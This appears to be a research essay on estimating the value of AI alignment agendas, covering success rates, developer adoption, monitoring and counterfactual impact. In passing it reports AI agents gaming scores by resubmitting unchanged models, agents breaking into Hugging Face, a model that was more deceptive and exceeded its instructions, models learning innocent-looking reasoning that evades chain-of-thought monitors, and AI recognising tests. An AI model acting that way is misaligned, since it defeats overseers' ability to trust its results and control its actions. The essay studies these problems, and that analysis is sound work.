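Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a more informative failure. It had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, which are neural networks that represent the activity inside a language model as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would match a recognisable concept, such as deception, and that they could use the dictionary to understand and monitor models.

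In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how well sparse autoencoders could detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. A linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, did better. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were still useful for some purposes but unlikely to transform interpretability, and gave priority to other work.

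The programme had no deadline like OpenAI's, so the right earlier estimate depends on the aim. A high p would have been right for finding dictionary entries that people can often interpret, which researchers had largely achieved by 2024. There was much less evidence that the programme would beat simpler methods at a task that matters for safety. Leike had told AXRP in 2023 that interpretability had no "slam dunk" results on language models yet. About 20% would have been a fair guess for this harder aim, and an estimate of 50% should have required at least one good result against a simple alternative.

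This failure should lower p for work on sparse autoencoders much more than for interpretability as a whole, because the linear probe that did better also uses a model's internal activity.

### Success rates in medicine and energy

Two programmes are far too few to give a success rate, but drug developers have thousands. The trade group BIO (2021), in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, followed drugs from their first trials in people to approval in the United States:

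| Stage | Share that succeed |
|---|---|
| Phase 1, mainly a test of safety | 52.0% |
| Phase 2, usually the first real test of whether the drug works | 28.9% |
| Phase 3, larger trials | 57.8% |
| Regulators' decision | 90.6% |
| All four | 7.9% |

In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) estimated a success rate of 13.8% for trials between 2000 and 2015, with 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. The rate therefore varies about tenfold within medicine, and nobody knows whether an alignment agenda's chance of success is closer to that of a cancer drug or a vaccine.

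Drugs have also outperformed many other candidates in laboratory and animal tests before their first trial in people. Most alignment agendas are at an earlier stage, so even 8% may be too high a starting estimate.

Suppose the funder starts from a 7.9% chance of success anyway. To reach 50%, she needs evidence that is about twelve times as likely to appear if the agenda is going to succeed as if it isn't. A leader's confidence is much weaker evidence than that, because leaders of failing agendas are often confident too. If 90% of successful agendas and 60% of unsuccessful ones have confident leaders, the leader's confidence raises her estimate only to about 11%. A working result of a kind that unsuccessful agendas rarely produce would raise it much more.

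Experts forecasting energy technology have erred in the other direction. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts for six technologies against their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and others from statistical models fitted to past data. Both kinds underestimated progress for almost every technology. Overall, the experts' median forecasts were further from the actual costs than the models' were, and their ranges were narrower and contained those costs less often.

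These were forecasts of cost, and a small shortfall matters less for the price of a solar panel than for the alignment of a superintelligence. But the narrow ranges are a reason to be wary of any expert who puts an agenda's chance of success between 4% and 6%. The direction of the error is harder to apply to alignment, because the energy experts were too pessimistic and the one leader who called his alignment plan likely to work seems to have been too optimistic.

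Alignment differs from drug development and solar power in ways that probably lower the chance of success. Regulators examine the measured outcome of a drug trial, but a faulty alignment method may look sound until someone relies on it. Unlike a drug, a capable AI might recognise a test and behave well for that reason. Engineers also had decades to make solar panels cheaper, and late improvements were still useful, whereas alignment research may have less time and may not help if it succeeds too late.

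Alignment experiments can be much faster than clinical trials, though, and software can run many of them at once. If Garriga-Alonso is right that failures are tolerable, the speed and number of experiments could outweigh a low success rate per attempt.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

The best evidence on fast iteration comes from AI agents that do the research themselves. In *A3* (2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton used an agent to reduce political bias, some jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic found that its agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This is one of the open problems in overseeing AI that is smarter than people.

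The largest comparison with people is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and power seeking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its score and tried again.

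The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result on three to five public benchmarks for each failure. A method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark, and the researchers disqualified it if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model.

The gains extended beyond particular tests. The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

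For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

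Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, so they couldn't revise them. That matters a great deal under this scoring rule, because an idea that greatly improved three benchmarks but missed the fourth scored zero, while an agent in that position could adjust its method. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

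The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The human participants may not have been the strongest in the field, since researchers at leading AI companies could have had more time, resources and motivation.

Cheating was a smaller problem. A monitor caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually when an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

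The study is strong evidence about agendas with narrow aims. If an agenda aims to reduce a measurable failure in a current model without making the model much less capable, a p well above 50% is now reasonable, because agents did this for all ten failures they tried. But p should be much lower for an agenda that aims to eliminate sycophancy, because the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap in two of the team's runs on it.

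The study is much weaker evidence that research with broad aims will succeed, because the researchers chose failures that already had benchmarks. They warn that the results may not extend to research whose quality is hard to judge. An earlier version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

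One experiment came closer to the Superalignment plan of using today's AI to align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was optimising that score, which covered only the ten failures.

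A model can do well on such tests and still have a serious problem that nobody measured. In September 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved. Automated researchers could presumably now work on those too, but they couldn't have done so before anyone knew what to measure.

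Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he worried much more about knowing how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned. So far, automated researchers have mostly shown strength at making systems more aligned, the problem that worried him less.

Suppose a broad agenda needs to solve one problem that people can measure and another that they can't easily check, with a 50% chance of solving the first and, given that, a 10% chance of solving the second. These invented figures show what automation might do to p:

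| Case | Measurable problem | Hard-to-check problem | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without automated researchers | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| They nearly always solve the measurable problem | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| They also help with the hard-to-check problem | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Their mistakes on the hard-to-check problem mislead people | 95% | 5% | 4.75% |

Here, p can at most double, however good the agents get at solving the measurable problem. The last row reflects an argument by Bowkis and others, which Chen and colleagues cite, that automated researchers can be dangerous where human judges fail to notice their errors. In that row, p is slightly lower than it would be without the agents, even though they almost double the chance of solving the measurable problem.

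## The chance that developers use the result

A successful alignment method reduces risk only once the companies that train dangerous systems use it. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* separates the initial alignment problem, which is to build the first very powerful AI systems that are safe, from the "deployment problem", which is the risk that someone in the world deploys a dangerous system anyway.

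The adoption probability, a, is the chance that the developers who matter use the result when it matters, given that the research succeeds. In the product formula, a is also conditional on the world heading for catastrophe, which probably lowers it. Suppose developers are equally likely to be cautious or reckless, and would adopt the method with probability 90% if cautious and 30% if reckless. The average is 60%. But if catastrophe is three times as likely with reckless developers, then developers are reckless in three quarters of the worlds heading for catastrophe, and a is 45%.

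The funder needs to know whether every developer able to cause the catastrophe will use the method, and use it properly when it matters. A researcher who expects companies to adopt her method may be thinking only of the leading developer.

### Averaging over developers

Developers differ, so the funder can estimate each one separately and take a weighted average:

a = w<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>a<sub>n</sub>

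Here a<sub>i</sub> is the chance that developer i uses the method, and w<sub>i</sub> is that developer's share of the threat, meaning the chance that a catastrophe of this kind would come from its systems. The shares sum to 100%.

Suppose the leading developer accounts for 40% of the threat and has a 90% chance of using the method, while the others account for 60% and each have a 30% chance. Then a is 40% × 90% + 60% × 30% = 54%. A funder who used the leader's 90% for everyone would overestimate the agenda's value by two thirds.

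Market shares are a poor guide to the weights, because a developer willing to adopt safety methods is probably more careful in other ways. If the leader's caution cuts its share of the threat to 25%, a falls to 45%. The weights also affect which improvements are worth funding. In the original example, raising the leader's chance by ten percentage points adds four points to a, while raising everyone else's by ten adds six. Making a method easy for less careful developers to use may be worth more than winning over the leader completely.

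The weighted average assumes that stopping one developer from causing a catastrophe prevents it altogether. The average is too high if another developer would cause the same catastrophe a few months later. In the extreme case, every developer that doesn't use the method eventually causes a catastrophe, so the method helps only if they all use it. Suppose the others in the example are three companies. If all four developers decide independently, the chance that they all adopt the method is 90% × 30% × 30% × 30%, or about 2.4%. If the other three always make the same decision, the chance is 90% × 30% = 27%.

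At the optimistic extreme, the leading developer could use its own safe AI to protect everyone from the other developers' AIs, so only that developer's decision about whether to use the result would matter.

| What it takes to prevent the catastrophe | a |
|---|---|
| The leader uses the method | 90% |
| The developer that would have caused the catastrophe uses it | 54% |
| All four use it, and the other three decide together | 27% |
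| All four use it, and each decides independently | 2.4% |

The four developers are equally willing to adopt the result in every row, so the funder's view of how the catastrophe would happen can matter more than anything she learns about the developers.

Most threats probably lie between these extremes. Suppose each of the four developers has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without the method, and no chance with it. The weighted average is 45%, because the shares are equal, and the method removes about 41% of the total risk. If each developer's chance without the method is 90% instead, the weighted average is still 45%, but the method removes less than 5% of the total risk. The weighted form is a good approximation when each developer is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it is inaccurate when a single careless developer is nearly certain to cause one.

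A developer that adopts the method may still fail to apply it correctly to the system that turns out to be dangerous. If the chance of correct use after adoption is 80% for the leader and 50% for the others, the estimate falls from 54% to about 38%.

### Cost, time pressure and law

Developers are more likely to use a method that takes little work to adopt. A monitoring tool can often be added to an existing system, whereas a new training procedure has to replace one that a company has spent years refining. This is a reason to give the two kinds of agenda different values of a, which can change their ranking. If the method also makes the finished AI less capable, the developer may lose customers to a rival. That risk lowers a unless the funder has already counted it in p.

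Even monitoring can slow developers down. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of what its models write as they reason. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process that triggered it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* calls the overhead of the new controls substantial. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow down its releases.

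A delay hurts a company more when its rivals are close behind. A developer that is three weeks ahead could lose its lead by spending an extra month on testing, while one with a two-year lead would barely be affected. Adoption is therefore likely to be lower if AI arrives quickly and several companies are about equally advanced.

Laws can reduce this pressure by requiring competitors to use the method too. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a law that raises each of the other three developers' chances from 30% to 80%, and that the leader's chance stays at 90%. If a is the weighted average of the four chances, it rises from 54% to 69%. If the method helps only when all four use it, and they decide independently given whether the law passes, a rises from 2.4% to 24%. But if one of the three is in a country that the law doesn't reach, a rises to only about 10%.

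Companies have started to adapt to laws weaker than the invented one. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. Explaining what a company does is easier than adopting a costly method, so a funder shouldn't assume that transparency rules would do as much as the invented law. In September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

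How much these moves raise *a* depends on political will, which can change faster than the technology. A serious accident might lead to strict rules within months, or governments might decide that falling behind a rival country is the greater danger. The funder could estimate *a* separately for high and low political will and average the two. She should use the same scenarios when she estimates *p*, since a government that forces companies to adopt safety methods might also give researchers more time.

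### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

The broadest comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. One of these areas, existential safety, covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its internal monitoring of models and its safety research.

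| Developer | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had already received some of the lowest possible grades for existential safety in the December edition.

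These grades are good evidence that the a<sub>i</sub> should differ. The top three companies are well ahead of the other six, so an estimate based on conversations with people at Anthropic or Google DeepMind shouldn't be applied to xAI or DeepSeek. But nobody can turn the grades into adoption probabilities. They combine written policies, benchmark results, protection for whistleblowers and much else, and a company could score badly overall and still adopt a cheap, effective method. The Institute also couldn't verify what companies claimed, and four of the nine didn't answer its survey.

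Promises are harder to interpret, because developers sometimes drop them. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

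This should lower *a* for methods that would require a company to stop or fall behind, but it is weaker evidence about less demanding methods. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, although it turned some future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, so its current wording is a poor guide to what the company will do several years from now.

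Anthropic's reasoning also suggests that developers' decisions are linked. If each company will accept a costly safeguard only when the others do, they will tend to adopt it together or not at all. When one careless developer is enough to cause the harm, this makes *a* higher than if they decided independently. Anthropic and OpenAI's 2026 calls for a pause were similarly conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time.

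OpenAI has nevertheless slowed down on its own. In July it reported that it had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks, because the model had failed in ways that earlier tests missed, and had restored limited access after adding safeguards. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. A company that has weakened its pledge may therefore still hold back a model, at least when the problem is visible and the model would also annoy customers.

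Much of the change at OpenAI came after something had gone wrong. The company now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal uses where they have access to tools, and says it learned from the Hugging Face incident that it couldn't rely on isolation alone. If the company's account is accurate, an adoption figure near 100% would be reasonable for monitoring at OpenAI in late 2026. If developers will adopt a method only after a frightening accident, *a* has to include the chance that such an accident happens in time and that people survive it.

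Companies can also adopt less than they promised. In September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, one of which, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought their access fell short of the pledge. A funder could reasonably count this as partial adoption, because the evaluators gained access they didn't have before, though less than Altman pledged.

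Even when a method is inexpensive and a company is willing to use it, carelessness can make it fail. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of bad intentions. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, including the reasoning in what is graded may teach the model to write innocent-looking thoughts. OpenAI therefore tries to keep chains of thought away from its graders. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI accidentally exposed them to automated graders in some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI's analysis of the consequences left it less concerned about these particular incidents, and the reviewer mostly agreed with that analysis.

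The accident shows that the chance of proper use is below 100% even when a method requires almost no resources and the company wants to follow it. We can't estimate the chance from this case, because "some of the training" could be a small or a large part. Better checks would help, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, which would give staff a chance to find such mistakes. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, so a funder shouldn't yet treat them as routine.

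### What the method removes once in use

The funder can separate the removal fraction, f, from adoption, a, by asking what would happen if everyone used the method as its designers intended. f accounts for any danger that would remain, and a accounts for any danger that comes from not using the method or using it wrongly. The case in which graders saw the chain of thought is a failure of use. The tests described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) are a failure of removal, because OpenAI ran them and they missed the long-task model's faults.

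Whether a failure lowers a or f can depend on how the funder defines the method. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index objected to relying on interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring because "detection is not prevention". If the method is only a monitor, a company that ignores its alarms lowers f. If it includes a rule to halt the AI after an alarm, ignoring the rule lowers a. Either definition works as long as she doesn't count the same failure twice.

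A method may also work better for some developers than for others. In the example where a is 54%, suppose the method removes 60% of the threat at the leading company, which has the staff to run it well, and 40% elsewhere, because the other companies' models are harder to monitor. Overall, the method removes 36% × 60% + 18% × 40%, or about 29%, of the threat. Applying the leader's 60% to everyone would give 32%. The difference is small here because most of the adoption is at the leader.

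The removal fraction can fall over time even as adoption rises. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) examines how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that predict text better, and models with certain design changes, reason better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Both measures are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but the team expects, based on both, that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

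Suppose chain-of-thought monitoring removes 60% of the threat from developers who use it, and those developers account for half the total threat today. Monitoring then reduces the total threat by 30%. If adoption rises to 90% by the time dangerous systems arrive, but monitoring removes only 20% of the threat from those systems, the overall reduction falls to 18%, though a funder who saw adoption grow might reasonably have expected it to rise.

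## What would have happened without the work

Suppose an alignment method works, developers use it, and it removes most of the threat it addresses. The team that found it can't claim all of that benefit if somebody else would have found it soon afterwards. The counterfactual share, c, corrects for this.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that if one group doesn't solve a problem, another usually solves it later. The first group's contribution is then the benefit the world gets from having the solution in the meantime. For example, a team that brings fusion power forward by a year gives the world one extra year of fusion power. He makes an exception for breaking a cipher to read a single message, because the solution has no further use. An alignment method is more like the cipher solution, because much of its value depends on whether it is ready when a particular dangerous AI system arrives.

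### How much a head start is worth

Suppose a team finishes an alignment method in 2031 that other researchers would have finished in 2033. The team's two-year head start matters only if the AI system that would cause a catastrophe without the method arrives between those dates. If that system arrives in 2030, neither version is ready in time, and if it arrives in 2035, the other researchers' version would have been ready anyway.

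To put a probability on this, assume that the critical AI arrives at a constant rate of h per year, so that it is always equally likely to appear in the next moment if it hasn't appeared yet. Divide a head start of t years into n short steps. The chance of an arrival in each step is about ht/n, so the chance of no arrival in any of them is (1 − ht/n)<sup>n</sup>, which approaches e<sup>−ht</sup> as the steps get shorter. The chance that the critical AI arrives during the head start is therefore

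c = 1 − e<sup>−ht</sup>

A one-year head start gives a c of about 18% at h = 0.2, where the average wait for the critical AI is five years, and about 5% at h = 0.05, where the average wait is 20 years. The invented agendas A and B both had a c of 20%, which requires a head start of 1.1 years at h = 0.2 and 4.5 years at h = 0.05.

Shorter timelines make each year of head start more valuable but make the team less likely to finish. Suppose the team will finish in five years, the others would finish in six, and the method is certain to work.

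| Arrival rate (h) | Average wait | Chance the team finishes in time | c | Chance the head start matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 78% | 5% | 3.8% |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 37% | 18% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 8% | 39% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.7% | 63% | 0.4% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, and it is highest when the average wait is about as long as the team needs. A funder who revises the average wait from five years to one but updates only c will more than triple her estimate of the team's value, when she should divide it by about 16.

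Few people can defend a single value of h. Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that plans should take this uncertainty seriously. Suppose the funder thinks h is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.2. The simple average of the two values of c is 11.5%, but c is conditional on the team finishing in time, which is more likely if AI arrives later. Weighting the two values accordingly lowers c to about 9%.

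The constant rate is a simplification. Someone who is sure that the critical AI will arrive in 2032 should assign a c of 100% to the team in the first example and 0% to a team that brings another method forward from 2036 to 2034.

### Would anyone else have found it?

The length of the head start depends on how soon other people would have had the same idea. Clancy reviews the evidence from science and patents in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology found that more than one team was working independently on 2.9% of proteins.

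From such figures, Clancy roughly estimates that if a researcher drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. Such gaps have occurred in mathematics. After the Cold War, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems, but nobody Diaconis had asked in America knew how to solve it.

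If other researchers would find the method at a constant rate of r per year, the head start has no fixed length. The question is then whether the critical AI or the rediscovery comes first. At any moment their chances of arriving are in the ratio h to r, so

c = h / (h + r)

| How soon others would find the method, on average | c at h = 0.05 | c at h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years (r = 0.025, about the rate for academic papers) | 67% | 89% |
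| 5 years (r = 0.2) | 20% | 50% |
| 1 year (r = 1) | 5% | 17% |

The top row would be good news for alignment researchers, but the 2.5% covers all kinds of ideas. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. A training method that makes AI products more useful is such an idea, since every developer has a reason to look for it. An obscure piece of theory is much less likely to be discovered by someone else. So c may be highest for the agendas that are least likely to succeed and be adopted.

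AI research agents will probably raise r for some methods, since they have already taken only hours to beat people's best ideas for fixing measurable alignment failures. If many organisations can run such agents, a human team that solves such a problem may have a head start of only weeks. If r = 10, which means an average head start of about five weeks, c is only 2% even at the faster arrival rate.

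### The value of one more researcher

A funder who adds money to an existing field usually gains a much shorter head start. In Cotton-Barratt's model, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R years, where R here is the annual spending on the problem when the solution arrives. If a field spends $200 million a year, an extra $1 million brings its solution forward by less than two days. At h = 0.2, c is then 0.1%. In a field that spends $20 million a year, the same grant brings the solution forward by 18 days, and c is 1%.

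In the model, the grant's benefit also includes the $1 million that somebody no longer has to spend at the end. If the other funders would use that money less well, the estimator can count each dollar as, say, 80 cents. Cotton-Barratt thought that including this would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two. He also assumed that other funders don't react to the grant. In practice, they may add their own money, or see that the field needs them less and leave.

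Taylor's 2022 career estimate divided the field's effect by its headcount, which gives the average effect per researcher. Suppose that each doubling of effort cuts the remaining risk by 5%, as a commenter proposed. Suppose also that the field has put in about 1,000 researcher-years, which is about ten doublings from the first researcher-year. If the risk is 20% today, it would have been about 33% without the field. On these assumptions, the average researcher-year so far has averted about 130 microdooms, but the next one would avert only about 15.

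The gap isn't always that wide. Taylor responded by adding a correction based on how much the field would achieve at half its size, assuming that the value of each further researcher falls exponentially. On this assumption, the next researcher is worth about 38% of the average if half the field would achieve 70% as much, and about 5% of the average if it would achieve 90% as much.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down such a function, because returns might increase over some range. Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, might be far better than everyone else and still have no chance of solving alignment by himself, while an organisation like Anthropic might have one. The people who complete such an organisation would then contribute more than average. This is a good reason to distrust any particular curve, but dividing by headcount assumes a straight line, which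 is no better supported.

The marginal values determine how to divide people between fields. *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* states the usual rule, which is to move labour until one more unit of research in either area lowers the probability of doom by the same amount. Its author guessed that this would mean about half the post's readers working on control. The rule also helps with a question Wentworth and Shlegeris left open, which is how a threat's share of the effort relates to its share of the risk.

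In the example, eliminating early scheming removes one percentage point of risk and eliminating the danger from superintelligence removes 81. Suppose that doubling the work on control would remove a tenth of the first amount, or 1,000 microdooms, and that doubling the work on superintelligence would remove a two-hundredth of the second, or about 4,000. If each further doubling in a field is worth as much as the last, the value of one more researcher is proportional to the value of a doubling divided by the field's size. One more researcher is therefore worth the same in both fields when the superintelligence field is four times the size of the control field. Control should then get 20% of the effort, although early scheming accounts for only 1.1% of the removable risk. If control already gets more than 20%, the next researcher should work on superintelligence.

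Ord argues that the benefit of work on existential risk also depends heavily on when people do it. Setting the direction of a field and helping it grow are worth more early on, while other work is worth more later.

### Replacing a person

A method's counterfactual share differs from that of the person who gets the job. Hazem reasons that a researcher contributes nothing if someone equally good would have taken the post. His default counterfactual share is 30%, which he calls a judgement call because he found no measurements. As evidence that new researchers are not fully replaceable, he says that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers is growing only 1.25-fold.

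Those growth rates could also mean that the people hired are easier to replace. If applicants are multiplying faster than jobs, there may be more good candidates for each post. The growth rates suggest that the people hired are hard to replace only if few applicants can do the work.

Hazem's rule also leaves out what the runner-up does next. Suppose the best candidate would avert 100 microdooms in the job and the runner-up would avert 80. If the best candidate takes the job, the runner-up finds other safety work and averts 30, for a total of 130. If the best candidate leaves the field, the runner-up takes the job and the total is 80. The best candidate therefore averts 50 more microdooms by taking the job, which is more than the difference of 20 between the two candidates but less than the full 100. If the best candidate would otherwise have done useful work on another agenda, the estimator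 has to subtract the value of that work.

### Work that makes things worse

Some research raises the risk, so its value needs terms with a minus sign:

net value = R × s × p × a × f × c − expected harm

An alignment project that fails can still do harm. It can produce a technique that speeds up AI development, lead a company to believe that its system is safe, or take people from better work. In the discussion of Hazem's model, Dickens suspects that research on aligning today's AI crowds out more important work on superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks that even nonsense does harm by distracting people.

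Hazem suggested modeling this as a 90% chance that each doubling of staff cuts the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. On average, each doubling then cuts the risk by 8%, which is only a fifth less than if there were no chance of harm. If the possible harm and benefit are the same size, the work raises the risk on average only when harm is more likely than benefit. Dickens didn't object to the arithmetic, but thought people should first be able to explain why past safety work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it. That seems right, since the probability and size of the harm both depend on the explanation.

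The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) argues that researchers needed a working basic method before they could study how it fails, and that more ambitious proposals build on the same techniques. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

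Christiano's main critic thought the effect was much larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He said training on good examples of dialogue would have worked nearly as well. The two agreed more closely on the amount of extra investment than on how much it sped up AI. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

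The critic also worried that ChatGPT had drawn in more companies and made regulation harder. These effects would raise the risk even if AI arrived on the same date, so the estimate needs a separate term for them.

Christiano said that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. Another commenter answered that in that case his work must have been neutral at best. Christiano replied that the main effect of most science is to make things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed quantitatively against the benefit. An estimator who assumes that the work made little difference to the harm needs a reason to assume that it made a large difference to the benefit.

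The two shares can differ, however, if the benefit and the harm begin at different times. Suppose researchers develop a method in 2018 that companies would otherwise have developed in 2022, when their models first became good enough to turn into products with it. Safety researchers gain four years of experiments, while the companies gain almost nothing. Christiano's defence is roughly this argument. The critic's evidence against it was that, in the roughly 18 months after GPT-3, the only other leading lab to set up its own RLHF training was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

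### When a week cancels the benefit

If the critical AI arrives earlier, every agenda has less time. At h = 0.2, losing a year reduces the expected benefit of invented agenda A by about 540 microdooms, because there is an 18% chance that the critical AI now arrives just before the method is ready. If the world has about twenty such agendas, losing a year adds roughly 10,000 microdooms of risk, and losing a week adds about 190.

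Suppose a piece of research averts 200 microdooms but also brings the critical AI forward:

| Critical AI arrives earlier by | Cost in microdooms | Net value in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 80 | +120 |
| 1 week | 190 | +10 |
| 4 weeks | 770 | −570 |
| 8 weeks | 1,530 | −1,330 |

The first row matches Christiano's guess of a few days for his own work. The last two match the critic's view, because half of 8 to 16 weeks is 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano and the critic could agree exactly on how much RLHF helped alignment and still disagree about whether the research was good for the world.

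Christiano thought a lost week does less harm than this. If safety researchers hold back a useful technique, companies underestimate what AI can do for longer, then invest faster once they find out. He expected this catch-up to cancel most of the benefit of any delay. If it cancels 80%, four weeks of acceleration amount to less than one lost week, and the net value in the third row rises from −570 to about +50 microdooms.

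He also thought a week in 2018 was worth little because so few people were working to reduce the risk. But if the critical AI arrives a week sooner, the lost week comes at the end, when many more people may be working on safety. His argument is stronger if the event that speeds up AI also makes safety work grow sooner, as he thought ChatGPT might have done by alerting people to what AI could do.

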